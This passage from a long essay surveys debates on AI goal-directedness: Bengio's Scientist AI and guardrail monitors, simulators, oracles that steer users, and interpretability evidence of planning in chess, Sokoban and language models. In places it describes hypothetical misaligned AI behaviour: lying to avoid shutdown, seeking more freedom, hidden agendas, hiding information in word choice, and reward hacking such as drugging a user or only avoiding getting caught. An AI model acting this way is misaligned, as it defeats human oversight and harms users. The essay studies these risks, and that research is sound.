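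One objection is that limited services could combine into a system that pursues open-ended goals, just as a company may pursue market share for decades even though most of its employees have limited jobs. If a planning service assigns tasks, reads the results and plans again, the combined system could behave much like a single AI that pursues goals. Drexler answered that people would have to build such a loop, and that they could use separately developed services to criticise its plans. He thought it would be fairly easy to prevent these services from colluding. His answer works only if people want to keep the loops short, and managers trying to raise a company's share price may not want to.

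### Language models as simulators

Drexler wrote before chatbots became widespread, and large language models do not look much like a collection of narrow services. *Simulators* (2022), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer janus, gives a different account of how a very broad system could lack goals. It compares a pretrained language model to the laws of physics. Physical laws govern both a thief and the police officer chasing him, but have no goals of their own. Similarly, a model that continues a story about the chase has to produce both characters' decisions, but does not share either character's goals.

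In janus's terms, the model is a simulator and the characters it produces are simulacra. A model that only predicts text can simulate characters with any goals and any level of competence up to its own. For example, if a prompt contains half of a chess game between a grandmaster and a beginner, a good predictor should continue with strong moves for the grandmaster and blunders for the beginner, whereas a chess engine would search for the best move for both players.

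People interact with the characters a language model plays, and these characters can have goals even if the model does not. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that a prompt tends to make a model imitate a particular kind of person, who may not be benevolent. Many people in an AI's position would want more freedom and would lie to avoid being shut down. If a model connected to the internet plays such a person convincingly, it hardly matters that the model itself has no goals. Bengio and colleagues accept that a model trained only to match human text is not goal-directed, but they add that developers usually make it so afterwards by training it on instructions and using RL from human feedback.

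### How Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his part in developing deep learning, wants an AI that explains what people write and does not imitate them. He and his colleagues call it Scientist AI. Their design depends on an analysis of agency into three "pillars", each of which comes in degrees:

- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it.
- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who cannot move, may be highly intelligent but has no affordances.
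- Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. A chess program has it because it prefers winning. A program that labels photographs of cats and dogs lacks it if its makers score only the accuracy of its probabilities, but acquires a preference if they give one animal twice the weight.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the dangers of losing control of an AI require intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the means to act on the world), so removing any one of the three would prevent most of those dangers. They would keep the intelligence, remove the goal-directedness and restrict the affordances as an additional precaution.

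The finished system would work as follows:

1. Its developers label contested statements in the data according to who made them. The sentence "this drug is safe" enters as the fact that a certain company wrote it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that the truth of the claim is then an open question for the system to weigh against the evidence.
2. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data. Each theory consists of statements about causes and effects, in ordinary or formal language. In the drug example, a theory might say that the drug damages the liver and that the company had a reason to hide it.
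3. An inference machine, which is a neural network, takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates the probability of Y given X. It averages over the theories, and gives more weight to the more probable ones.
4. The user receives the probability, and can ask for explanations in more and more detail. The system keeps no memory of the exchange.

The averaging is meant to prevent false confidence. Suppose two theories explain the evidence about a new solvent equally well, but one gives it a 40% chance of poisoning a river and the other gives it a 0% chance. The inference machine should output 20%. An ordinary neural network might learn only the harmless theory and output zero, because either theory would do equally well in training.

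Bengio and colleagues separate the world model from the inference machine because describing how something works is often much easier than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on about a page, but playing well takes a large network. AlphaGo became better than any human by practising on games it generated from the rules. Similarly, a world model could generate practice questions for the inference machine, which would then need less data from the real world.

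### The training objective

Standard reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever scores highest, so the model may settle on a single answer. Bengio and colleagues would instead use methods such as generative flow networks, which learn to produce each candidate in proportion to its score. If three theories have scores of 6, 3 and 1, a maximiser learns to propose the first every time, while a flow network learns to propose them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A theory's score is its prior probability multiplied by how probable the theory makes the data. The prior halves with every additional bit needed to describe the theory, as in Solomonoff induction.

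Training still optimises something, but the best possible result is one correct set of probabilities, which leaves the system no room to choose an answer for its effects. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the system closer to those probabilities, making it safer and more accurate. They contrast this with agents trained on reward, for which more computing power also makes it easier to find ways to cheat.

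The guarantee applies only in the limit, and real training always stops short of it. The network may never come across a good theory, in which case it cannot give that theory any weight. When Bengio and colleagues proposed the design, researchers had tried these methods only on narrow subjects, with theories short enough for networks far smaller than the leading models. The most important open question for the plan was whether the methods would work for a theory of nearly everything.

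Several further restrictions are meant to keep the system from developing goals. It trains on a fixed body of data, so it cannot earn a better score by changing the world. It treats every question as new and gives the same answer to the same question, so it cannot carry a plan from one conversation to the next. It should also refuse questions with impossible premises. A conditional probability is the chance that the premise and the answer are both true, divided by the chance that the premise is true. If the premise has no chance of being true, the calculation is zero divided by zero, and training would accept any answer, which could include one that serves a hidden goal.

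Some theories might contain a hidden agent. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this worry about ideal predictors like Solomonoff's, which consider every program, including programs that contain minds with their own plans. Bengio and colleagues reply that an agenda makes a theory longer. Ten extra bits of instructions would divide its prior probability by 1,024, and plotting would use up computation that the system needs for accurate predictions. This reply is strong against an agent added to a theory that already works, but weaker against a short theory whose ordinary laws produce agents, as the laws of physics did. Bengio and colleagues say this threat needs more research.

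### A check on other systems

Bengio and colleagues expect companies to build agents anyway, and suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions before they take effect. It would estimate the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and block the action if that probability is too high.

Suppose a hospital's agent has to avoid harming patients, and proposes deleting some old records. The risk of harm may be 0.1% if harm means only direct injury, but 8% if it includes delays in later treatment. A guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the deletion, because the second interpretation is reasonable even if the hospital had not thought of it. When the guardrail's estimate is uncertain, it should apply a stricter limit. Bengio and colleagues would first adapt existing language models to serve as the guardrail,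 and later replace them with a system trained from scratch.

A guardrail cannot reliably judge plans it does not understand. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says the guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. This is demanding because somebody would have to train the guardrail at about the same scale as the most capable agents and keep up as those agents improved.

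### What LawZero has produced

Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, on 3 June 2025 to develop the idea, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. TRT World reported initial funding of $30 million and a staff of more than a dozen researchers. Bengio said the aim was to demonstrate the method and so persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models.

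Its main theoretical result so far is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which a team led by Bengio published in July. The central idea is consequence invariance, meaning that training never rewards the predictor for what happens in the world because of its answers. LawZero's accompanying announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), summarises the argument. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers. Training does not encourage this, and it penalises the inaccurate probabilities this would require. So, under stated conditions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

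Suppose a harmful plan works only if 20 answers are all wrong, each in a particular direction, either too high or too low. If the errors were random, all 20 would line up about once in a million times. On the scale of optimisation power, that is a 20-bit target, and nothing in the training aims at it. But a bias running through the training texts could skew all 20 answers together, and the million-to-one estimate would no longer hold. The argument therefore depends on its assumptions, which LawZero proposes experiments to test.

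The safety case is also limited to the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals. It does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents that use the predictor as a component. On 27 July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale. So LawZero's public case still depended mainly on a design and a proof, with much of the practical evidence yet to come.

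### Why tools might lose to agents

People were arguing about AI without goals long before Scientist AI. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could build "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which finds a good route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools.

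Part of Gwern's argument is commercial. A tool has to wait for a person to approve each decision, so a trading firm that used one would lose to a firm whose program traded by itself. The other part is about intelligence. A system can improve by choosing which data to learn from, which calculations to run and when to stop thinking. These choices are actions too, and reinforcement learning is a way of learning to make them well. He concluded that an AI which only makes inferences from whatever it receives will be less intelligent than one that controls its own learning and thinking.

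Bengio and colleagues accept much of this. They describe reasoning and planning as optimisation problems, and they would let the inference machine spend more time on hard questions, looking for short explanations that make its answer less uncertain. But they would not give it preferences about the outside world. A system can recheck a calculation to get the answer right without having a preference about whether a river stays clean.

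Gwern's argument therefore works against the idea of a tool that never chooses anything, but it does not show that choices about what to compute must develop into plans to affect the world. They might if developers reward a model for the results of those choices in the world, because the model could then learn to value those results. Scientist AI avoids such rewards, and may as a result learn to think less effectively than its competitors.

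### Choosing experiments

Science is a harder test than Google Maps, because scientists have to decide what to find out. Bengio and colleagues propose choosing experiments by information gain, or how much the result is likely to reduce uncertainty about the theories. If two theories are equally probable, an experiment gains nothing when they predict the same result, and one bit when they predict opposite results, because the outcome then settles the question.

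Nobody could calculate the information gain for every possible experiment, so the proposed system would sample an experiment, a theory that bears on it, and a result that the theory makes likely. From many such imaginary trials, one network would learn to estimate information gain. Another would learn to suggest experiments, producing the more informative ones more often. A guardrail would remove the dangerous experiments, and people would carry out the rest.

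Scientist AI's experiment generator optimises in the sense of hitting a small target, because most possible experiments are useless and it has to find the few that are not. It is also close to being an agent. Genewein and colleagues describe a "knowledge-seeking" agent that chooses actions to reduce its own uncertainty as much as possible. This agent has the same measure of success as the generator, but it pursues knowledge over time and acts for itself.

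Scientist AI stays clear of pursuing goals because it suggests experiments one at a time and people decide what to do with them. Bengio and colleagues still see a risk that it could suggest ways of tampering with the source of the information. They propose excluding such methods from the experiments it may consider, and having it treat its own computations as outside the world it is reasoning about. That should work for laboratory chemistry, where researchers can read a proposal before they try it, but it would be much harder to enforce in a laboratory that ran thousands of automated experiments a day.

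### Predictions that alter what they predict

An explainer also affects the world through its readers. Suppose depositors will panic if a trusted AI says their bank will probably fail, and stay calm if it says the bank is safe. Forecasts of a 5% and a 95% chance of failure could then both prove accurate. An AI free to publish either would be deciding what happened to the bank, even if it cared only about accuracy.

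Bengio and colleagues would instead ask how likely the bank is to fail if nobody ever sees the forecast. This question has one answer, which does not depend on how people react to it. A second copy of the system could then judge whether publishing the answer would do harm.

The method removes the AI's freedom to choose, but it may give the reader the wrong number. If the bank has a 30% chance of failing when nobody reads the forecast, publishing that number might alarm depositors enough to bring the bank down. The second copy could withhold the forecast, which would be safer but would not help anyone who needed to know about the bank. The problem hardly arises for questions about stars or proteins, which don't react to forecasts.

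Genewein and colleagues raise a more serious version of this concern. They describe an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, whose only goal is to minimise its future errors. This goal gives it a reason to make the world more predictable and to steer its users towards easier questions. They conclude that basic safety problems remain even for systems that only produce text.

LawZero proposes consequence invariance to address this problem. Under it, a predictor is never rewarded for the effects of its answers, so training gives it no incentive to steer anyone. But this is a property of the training process, and developers could lose it without noticing. If they released several versions and kept the one whose forecasts came true most often, they would again be rewarding real-world effects, because a version that nudged its readers into fulfilling its forecasts would have an advantage.

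### Pressure from the market

Companies may not want a non-agentic AI, even if its design is sound. Genewein and colleagues note that human feedback is slow and expensive for both training and supervising AI systems, which gives developers a reason to make the systems more autonomous. They expect that the systems with the greatest impact will probably be fully autonomous agents, although superhuman performance may not strictly require agency. In an interview summarised in Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio also acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still betting on agents because of the prospect of quick profits and lower costs.

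Bengio and colleagues give a partly political reply. They hope governments will find it easier to agree on limits for agents if a safer kind of AI can deliver many of the same benefits. They also say that no technical solution is enough without laws and treaties, in part because someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers.

The explainer suits the market better as a guardrail than as a stand-alone scientist. If an agent takes 1,000 steps an hour and a person needs a minute to approve each one, an hour of the agent's work takes almost 17 hours to check. Companies have good reason to drop that check, and an automatic check might let them keep some supervision at a price they would accept. But an agent with goals would then be doing the work, and the explainer would only monitor it.

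## The view that AI mixes search with learned answers

Some writers think that capable AI systems, like people, will search for some answers and produce others directly from what they learned in training, and that the balance between the two affects how much a system behaves like an optimiser. Because a single network may do both, it is harder to classify than an agent checked by a guardrail. In that case, the agent and the guardrail are separate systems, and an engineer can say which of them pursues a goal.

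In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), the AI researcher Beren Millidge gave this view its usual terms: direct optimisation, which searches afresh for each answer, and amortised optimisation, which applies a mapping learned from many solved cases. Amortised optimisation spreads the computation used in training over all the later answers, each of which then takes little further computation.

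### Two formulas

Millidge wrote his formulas for a statistical problem, in which the answer is a setting of a probability distribution. A simpler version, close to one that a reader of the post proposed, also covers the choice of a chess move:

direct optimisation: answer = argmin over y in A of L(x, y)

amortised optimisation: φ* = argmin over φ of the average of ℓ(y*, f_φ(x)) over all (x, y*) in D; answer = f_φ*(x)

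"Argmin" means "the choice that makes what follows as small as possible". In the direct formula, x is the board position, A is the set of legal moves and y is one of those moves. L(x, y) is the loss, a number that is lower for better moves, such as the chance of not winning after playing y.

In the amortised formula, D is a set of solved cases, each pairing a position x with a good move y*. The network f_φ, with weights φ, turns a position into a move. The error ℓ measures how far the network's move is from the recorded one. Training looks for φ*, the weights that minimise the average error. The trained network then chooses a move for a new position by calculating f_φ*(x).

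Both formulas involve minimisation, but the direct optimiser minimises over moves each time it has to play, while the amortised optimiser minimises over weights before the game starts.

Suppose White can either capture an undefended bishop or move the king. After the capture, White's chance of winning is 90% if Black replies badly and 20% if Black replies well. After the king move, it is 60% if Black replies badly and 50% if Black replies well. A program that searches one reply ahead scores each move by Black's best reply, so it moves the king. A network may have learned from thousands of games only that capturing an undefended bishop is nearly always right, in which case it will take the bishop.

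### What unlimited computing power would do

With unlimited computing power, a direct optimiser finds the best answer according to its objective. In chess that would be perfect play, even if nobody had ever played perfectly. An amortised optimiser learns the best possible description of its data. If 70% of the players in its training games castled in some position and 30% advanced a pawn, it will give those two moves probabilities of 70% and 30%. It will give almost no probability to a third move that wins by force if nothing in the games points to that move.

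Millidge applies this to a proposal to use language models in research by asking a future model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to make AI safe. The training data contain no such book, only present-day speculation about what it might say, so a better model would imitate that speculation more convincingly. He considers this the correct behaviour for a system whose task is to model its data.

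One reader objected that developers with unlimited computing power would not keep the data fixed. They could use much of that power to generate new experience, and an amortised system trained on enough of it would learn the solutions a direct optimiser would have found, including unwanted ones. The objection is sound, because the limit Millidge describes holds for a given set of data, and chess programs already use search to improve their data.

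### Three ways to play chess

A program could play chess by search alone, with only the rules and a great deal of computing power. Millidge thinks a purely amortised player, which relies only on learned answers, would have to train on millions of games. In practice, strong engines combine the two methods. Stockfish, the strongest engine when researchers ran the comparison below, searches through future moves and uses a small neural network to judge the positions it reaches.

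Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess without searching. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning with each legal move in each position, at 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To play, the network scores each legal move, usually about 30 of them, without examining the opponent's replies, and a simple rule picks the move with the highest score.

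In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached an Elo rating of 2895, grandmaster level. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Against other programs on the site, its rating was only 2299. One possible reason is that people resign lost positions while programs play on. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between engines and tested them on 10,000 puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move was right.

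| Player | Searches during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, move-suggesting network alone | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, position-judging network alone | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with search | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Memory can't explain the network's results, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. It had learned something general about chess from Stockfish's answers, although it remained about 400 Elo points behind Stockfish. The players differ in their training and in how much of the game's history they receive, so small gaps between them mean little. The three AlphaZero rows are easier to interpret, because search is the main thing that changes. Search added 478 Elo points to the better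 of the two networks, which means that the network with search would be expected to score about 94% in a match against the same network without it.

AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind developed, learned by playing against itself. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the procedure for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine of the same kind:

1. One part of the network suggests promising moves, and another estimates who will win from a given position.
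2. A search explores possible continuations. It spends most of its effort on moves that the network suggests or that lead to positions the network rates highly.
3. The engine plays the move that the search visited most often.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its suggestions match how often the search visited each move, and its estimates match the results of the games.

The search produces the solved cases that the network learns from. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better cases. So a fixed set of human games doesn't limit this amortised optimiser.

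The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained also shows that a system can act like an optimiser without searching. In most positions, an opponent would predict its play well by assuming that it picks moves to win, so by that standard it is goal-directed. The prediction fails in some won positions. The training data gave every forced checkmate the same value of 100%, so several moves may tie for the highest score, and the network has no memory of its earlier moves. It can start towards one checkmate, switch to another, and end up failing to win. The researchers had to let Stockfish choose among the best moves in such positions.

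### Why Millidge expected a mainly amortised mixture

Millidge thought that the first artificial general intelligence would probably rely mostly on learned answers and use search only some of the time, though he was "highly uncertain". His main reason was the amount of computation search requires. As with AIXI, the number of futures to consider multiplies with every turn. In chess, with about 30 legal moves per turn, looking 10 turns ahead means considering about 590 trillion sequences of moves. A trained network uses roughly the same amount of computation for every position.

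Chess is also an easy case for search. The rules are known, both players see the whole board and nothing happens by chance. Someone planning a product launch can't list all the possible actions or see what competitors are doing, and has to allow for luck. Small errors in a long plan also compound. In a reply to a reader, Millidge pointed out that engineers who control machines usually replan at every step, because feedback soon makes the old plan obsolete.

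His other reason was that people seem to work this way. They do familiar tasks more or less automatically, especially when they are tired or busy, and plan deliberately when something is new and important. They can also switch between the two as the task requires, whereas an engine like AlphaZero uses its network in the same places in every search.

*Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* (2023), a summary of the post on LessWrong, treats direct and amortised optimisation as the ends of a spectrum and suggests that no better algorithm will remove the difficulty of searching in rich environments. A commenter answered that people are good at direct optimisation when they want to be. In his view, amortised optimisation is one of several tools for steering towards outcomes, and engineers could build a determined planner entirely from learned parts. AlphaZero is evidence for this,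 since its search would be much weaker without its network. A system can spend most of its computation on amortised optimisation and still pursue one objective throughout.

The proportions matter for safety because, in Millidge's view, a direct optimiser's behaviour can depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before, while an amortised system's behaviour depends on how its training generalises. But the distinction between search and learned answers does not match the one between the pursuer and the explainer. The pursuer could act on habits that used to raise a share price, without searching, and the explainer could search through millions of possible proofs and then stop.

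### Learned optimisers, selection and control

Training by amortised optimisation can produce a network that does direct optimisation, because for some problems the mapping that best fits the solved cases may be one that solves each new case by search. A reader of the 2023 summary illustrated this with a deliberately contrived learner that can become either a search algorithm or something random, and keeps whichever fits the data better. If the data came from a good search, the learner will become a search algorithm. The example shows that knowing the training method is not enough to rule out search in the finished model.

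Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the standard account of such learned optimisers in 2019. They count a system as an optimiser only if it runs an internal search guided by an objective that it explicitly represents. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser by this definition because it does not search.

Abram Demski, an AI theorist, thought the definition left out something important. In *Selection vs Control*, he divides optimisation into two kinds. A selection process can try many options, evaluate each one and keep the best, and only the final choice counts. One example is an algorithm that tests thousands of wing shapes in a simulator. A control process has to steer a single course of events as it unfolds, as a heat-seeking missile does when it corrects its course during its only flight.

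A plant is a controller like a thermostat, but far more complicated. It turns towards light, sends roots towards water and generally survives in a difficult environment, apparently without representing a target or comparing plans, so Hubinger's definition excludes it. Demski argues that a powerful controller of this kind could do serious harm if it steered towards the wrong thing, though not by secretly planning a betrayal.

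Choosing a baseline for optimisation power is also harder with controllers. A selection process has a list of options to compare the result with, but a controller such as a guided missile takes only one path, so an observer has to decide what else could have happened.

Chess programs involve both selection and control. Playing is control because each move changes the game for good, but the program chooses the move by selecting among imagined continuations. Demski notes that the most powerful controllers anyone knows how to build contain a search, which can be only as good as its model of the world. He came to suspect that selection and control are partly two ways of analysing the same system. That seems right for chess programs, and it means that researchers cannot tell from successful steering whether a system contains a search, so they have to examine the network itself.

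### Can a network search in a single pass?

Millidge thought that the design of current networks would make it hard for powerful learned optimisers to form. A language model produces each word or part of a word in one forward pass, in which information goes once through a fixed number of layers. A tree search has to repeat the same steps many times and follow branches of different lengths, and a single pass has no loop for doing this.

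One critic replied that nobody knows what kind of network a direct optimiser needs, and that the range of computations a network can do without loops is "surprisingly large and rich". He added that language models imitate people who plan, which suggests that something close to search happens inside them. Another reader answered that large-scale training could equally produce rules of thumb that look like planning. Both explanations were plausible, but neither person had examined the inside of a network.

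In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that suggests moves in Leela Chess Zero, without the engine's search. It has 15 layers and uses a separate set of numbers, or activations, for each of the 64 squares. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one of these puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, h4 should affect its decision to move the knight.

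To test this, they made a small change to each position that altered the correct move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced the activations for one square with those from the changed position. Doing this in a middle layer for the square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) had an average effect large enough to cut the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the square of the player's first move, the most influential other square had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

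They also found a component that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the immediate one, through a single number out of about 1.5 million of that type in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this number to zero had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower. They also trained a simple program to identify the later move from the activations, and it was right 92% of the time. The same kind of program was right 15% of the time on a network with random weights.

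These results are good evidence that the network uses future moves to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play, which they would call search, and they chose puzzles in which look-ahead was likely. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the same engine's network could process information about the board up to seven moves ahead, and that it considered alternative sequences of moves, although this varied a great deal between positions.

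So Millidge was too pessimistic about what a single pass can do, at least in chess, but his claim was about powerful search. Adding search would hardly help if the network already did everything a full search does, but in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament it raised the rating of Leela's position-judging network from 2418 to 2858. They also made their own network deeper while keeping the number of weights the same, since more layers might allow more steps of look-ahead. It solved 54.7% of a set of puzzles with 2 layers and 81.3% with 16, but 32 layers brought no further gain.

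### When learned habits overrule look-ahead

Sandmann and colleagues read off the move that the Leela network would have chosen after each layer. In many puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first in a middle or late layer but output a different one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Nearly half of the forgotten ones ended in checkmate.

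The network still looked ahead on the forgotten puzzles. When the researchers repeated the earlier tests on them, they found the same signs of look-ahead, though somewhat weaker. But 87% of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Its last layers appeared to favour safe play, which is sensible in most games. When the researchers changed the activations so that the network responded less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

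They also checked whether training had rewarded the wrong moves. They ran the search that generates Leela's training data on these positions, and it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. Training would therefore have rewarded the right move if such positions had come up, but they were probably too rare. In these puzzles, a learned habit overrode a calculated answer within a single pass of one network. An engineer who found the look-ahead and assumed it controlled the output would have predicted the wrong move thousands of times.

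### Planning in Sokoban

Leela's network learned from the results of a search, so it may contain traces of one for that reason. Sokoban offers a test in which nobody supplied a search at any stage. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible. Researchers studied agents that learned the game by reinforcement learning alone, with no built-in model of it. Unlike a standard language model, these agents have loops. They go through three layers three times before each move and carry information over to the next move.

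People already suspected that these agents planned, partly because the agents solved more levels when they had extra time to think. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), which analyses the mechanism in one of the agents, reports this and the other earlier reasons. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues looked for the plan itself. They trained a simple program to predict from the network's activations which way each box would move, and it did so up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

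To test whether the agent uses the plan that can be read from its activations, the researchers edited the activations to represent a different push. The box then moved in the new direction in 49% of cases on average. At least one of the alternative directions worked without getting a box permanently stuck 82% of the time. Six extra steps of thinking at the start raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%, as the plan became longer and more accurate. The agent also learned to walk in circles before a risky push, and its plan changed 60% faster while it did so.

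Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching. A plan is a sequence of future actions, whereas a search produces several candidate plans, evaluates their outcomes and picks the best. They found strong evidence that the network had a plan but no sign that it assigned values to competing plans, so they concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search in this sense.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes the same type of agent differently. The researchers saw plans grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, which resembles bidirectional search. In one level, the agent planned an attractive route, abandoned it as impossible and planned a longer one.

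The two accounts are compatible if the agent keeps improving one plan and rarely holds several complete plans at once. It would then meet Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, but it is not clearly a learned optimiser under Hubinger's definition, because nobody has found an explicit objective that scores the options. The agent still predicts the consequences of its actions and uses those predictions to decide how to act, an ability that reinforcement learning produced without anyone designing it.

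### Planning a rhyme

Language models are harder to test because their plans rarely have a clear shape, but rhyme is an exception. Someone writing a second line to rhyme with "night" might choose "light" first, then the words that lead up to it. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic looked for this kind of planning in their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that they found representations of the planned rhyme before the model wrote it. When they altered these representations, both the final word and the words leading up to it changed.

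This is stronger evidence than being able to read the rhyme in advance, because the early words changed to fit a word that came later. But *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports that the researchers found representations of planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

Follow-up work has given mixed results, partly because researchers define planning differently. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* requires an internal representation that causes the model both to produce a particular later word (forward planning) and to write text before it that makes the word fit (backward planning). For example, a model that is going to write "elephant" has to write "an" before it, not "a". By this standard, Qwen-3 models planned their rhymes forwards but not backwards.

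*What's the plan?* (2026) reports both kinds of planning in 23 openly available models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. It tested for planning by adding the average difference in activations between two kinds of prompt and seeing how the output changed. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that only the larger models in each family had information about the rhyme at the line break, before the new line began.

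*Planning or Improvisation?* found no plan at the line break in several small models. Across 8,640 lines of verse, its interventions there never changed the rhyme, but the same interventions did when applied as the model wrote the rhyming word. These models seem to choose the rhyme when they reach it. Size may explain the difference from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is probably hundreds of times larger. That would fit the finding that planning grows stronger with scale, but it is harder to square with *What's the plan?*, which reports planning in models of about a billion weights. The two projects used different methods, and it is not yet clear which is the better test.

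Rhyme may also be unrepresentative. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) tried to locate planning in other subjects, including computer code and cooking. It could not apply its method because the small models it studied had no internal features for those subjects as distinct as the ones for rhyme. The models might still plan there in ways the method can't detect. Choosing a rhyme a few words early is a modest kind of planning, and none of these results shows a model comparing many possible lines and keeping the best.

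### Searching in writing

Millidge's argument about the single forward pass matters less once a model can write down its reasoning. Each fragment of text the model writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, which gives the model the loop that a single pass lacks. If a model has 60 layers and writes 5,000 fragments before answering, a chain of reasoning can run through as many as 300,000 layers. Millidge anticipated this: he described step-by-step reasoning as a very basic form of planning, and pointed out that a learned optimiser could form across many passes even if it could not fit into one.

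The loop carries little information because the results of the last layer can return to the first only through the written text. If a model chooses among 100,000 possible fragments, each one can carry at most about 17 bits. That is enough for a model to note that one approach has failed and try another, as people do on paper. The notes may be incomplete, however, and Millidge suggested that a model could hide extra information in its choice of words.

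Developers can also put the search outside the model. One reader of his post gave the example of generating many answers, scoring each with a second model and keeping the best. Picking the best of 1,024 answers adds about 10 bits of optimisation, measured by the second model's ranking, to what the first model does alone. Reinforcement learning can instead use the same scores to train the first model to produce a good answer in one attempt. The search then takes place during training, and the finished model gives an amortised answer.

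Sandmann and colleagues liken models that reason at length to Leela. They describe the language model as guiding a search through possible chains of thought, after which reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards trains the model on the successful chains. This is close to AlphaZero's loop, with written reasoning in place of chess moves. The comparison is imperfect, because a model writing a single chain does not keep a tree of options or record a score for each. But a model that tries a proof, finds a mistake and starts again is doing what Demski calls selection, because it is choosing among options it can try.

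Such a model relies on learned judgement even while it searches. Its sense of which approach to try comes from training, as does much of its skill at spotting mistakes, but the order in which it tries, checks and abandons approaches depends on the problem. Developers can increase the share of search without changing the weights, by letting the model write for longer or generate more answers. The amount of search therefore depends partly on settings chosen for each run, so examining the network alone is not enough to establish how strongly the whole system will optimise.

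## The view that imitation comes first and optimisation must follow

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make brain-like AI safe, thinks today's language models get nearly all their skill from imitating people, and that this is why they mostly behave decently. He doesn't think imitation can take AI far beyond what people already know. He argues that going further will require systems that choose actions by their predicted effects, and that these systems will be ruthless unless there is a technical breakthrough. He therefore agrees with many optimists about current models, but with the most pessimistic writers about what comes next.

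### Two explanations for an impressive feat

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) starts from the same premise as the writers who equate intelligence with optimisation, which is that random actions are unlikely to achieve anything impressive, such as running a company for years or inventing a new science. He argues that only two explanations of such success work in practice.

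Pretraining teaches a model by imitation. When the next letter in the training text is "a", the model becomes more likely to write "a" itself, so learning to predict people is also learning to act like them. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that nothing like this happens in the brain. Someone who watches a skateboarder learns to expect certain sights and sounds, but riding a skateboard requires sending commands to their own muscles. People imitate when they want to, so they are more likely to take up skateboarding if they admire the skateboarder than if they despise him. A pretrained model copies people without wanting anything, and it picks up their habits and apparent motives along with their skills.

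The other explanation is consequentialism, which is how reinforcement learning agents and planning programs work. Byrnes thinks these systems are ruthless by default, because their designers built them to find whatever scores highest. If the objective is to make the user happy, the best-scoring plan may be to drug the user. If the objective penalises lying, the system may learn only to avoid getting caught. Byrnes does not object to ruthless programs that play chess or design chips.

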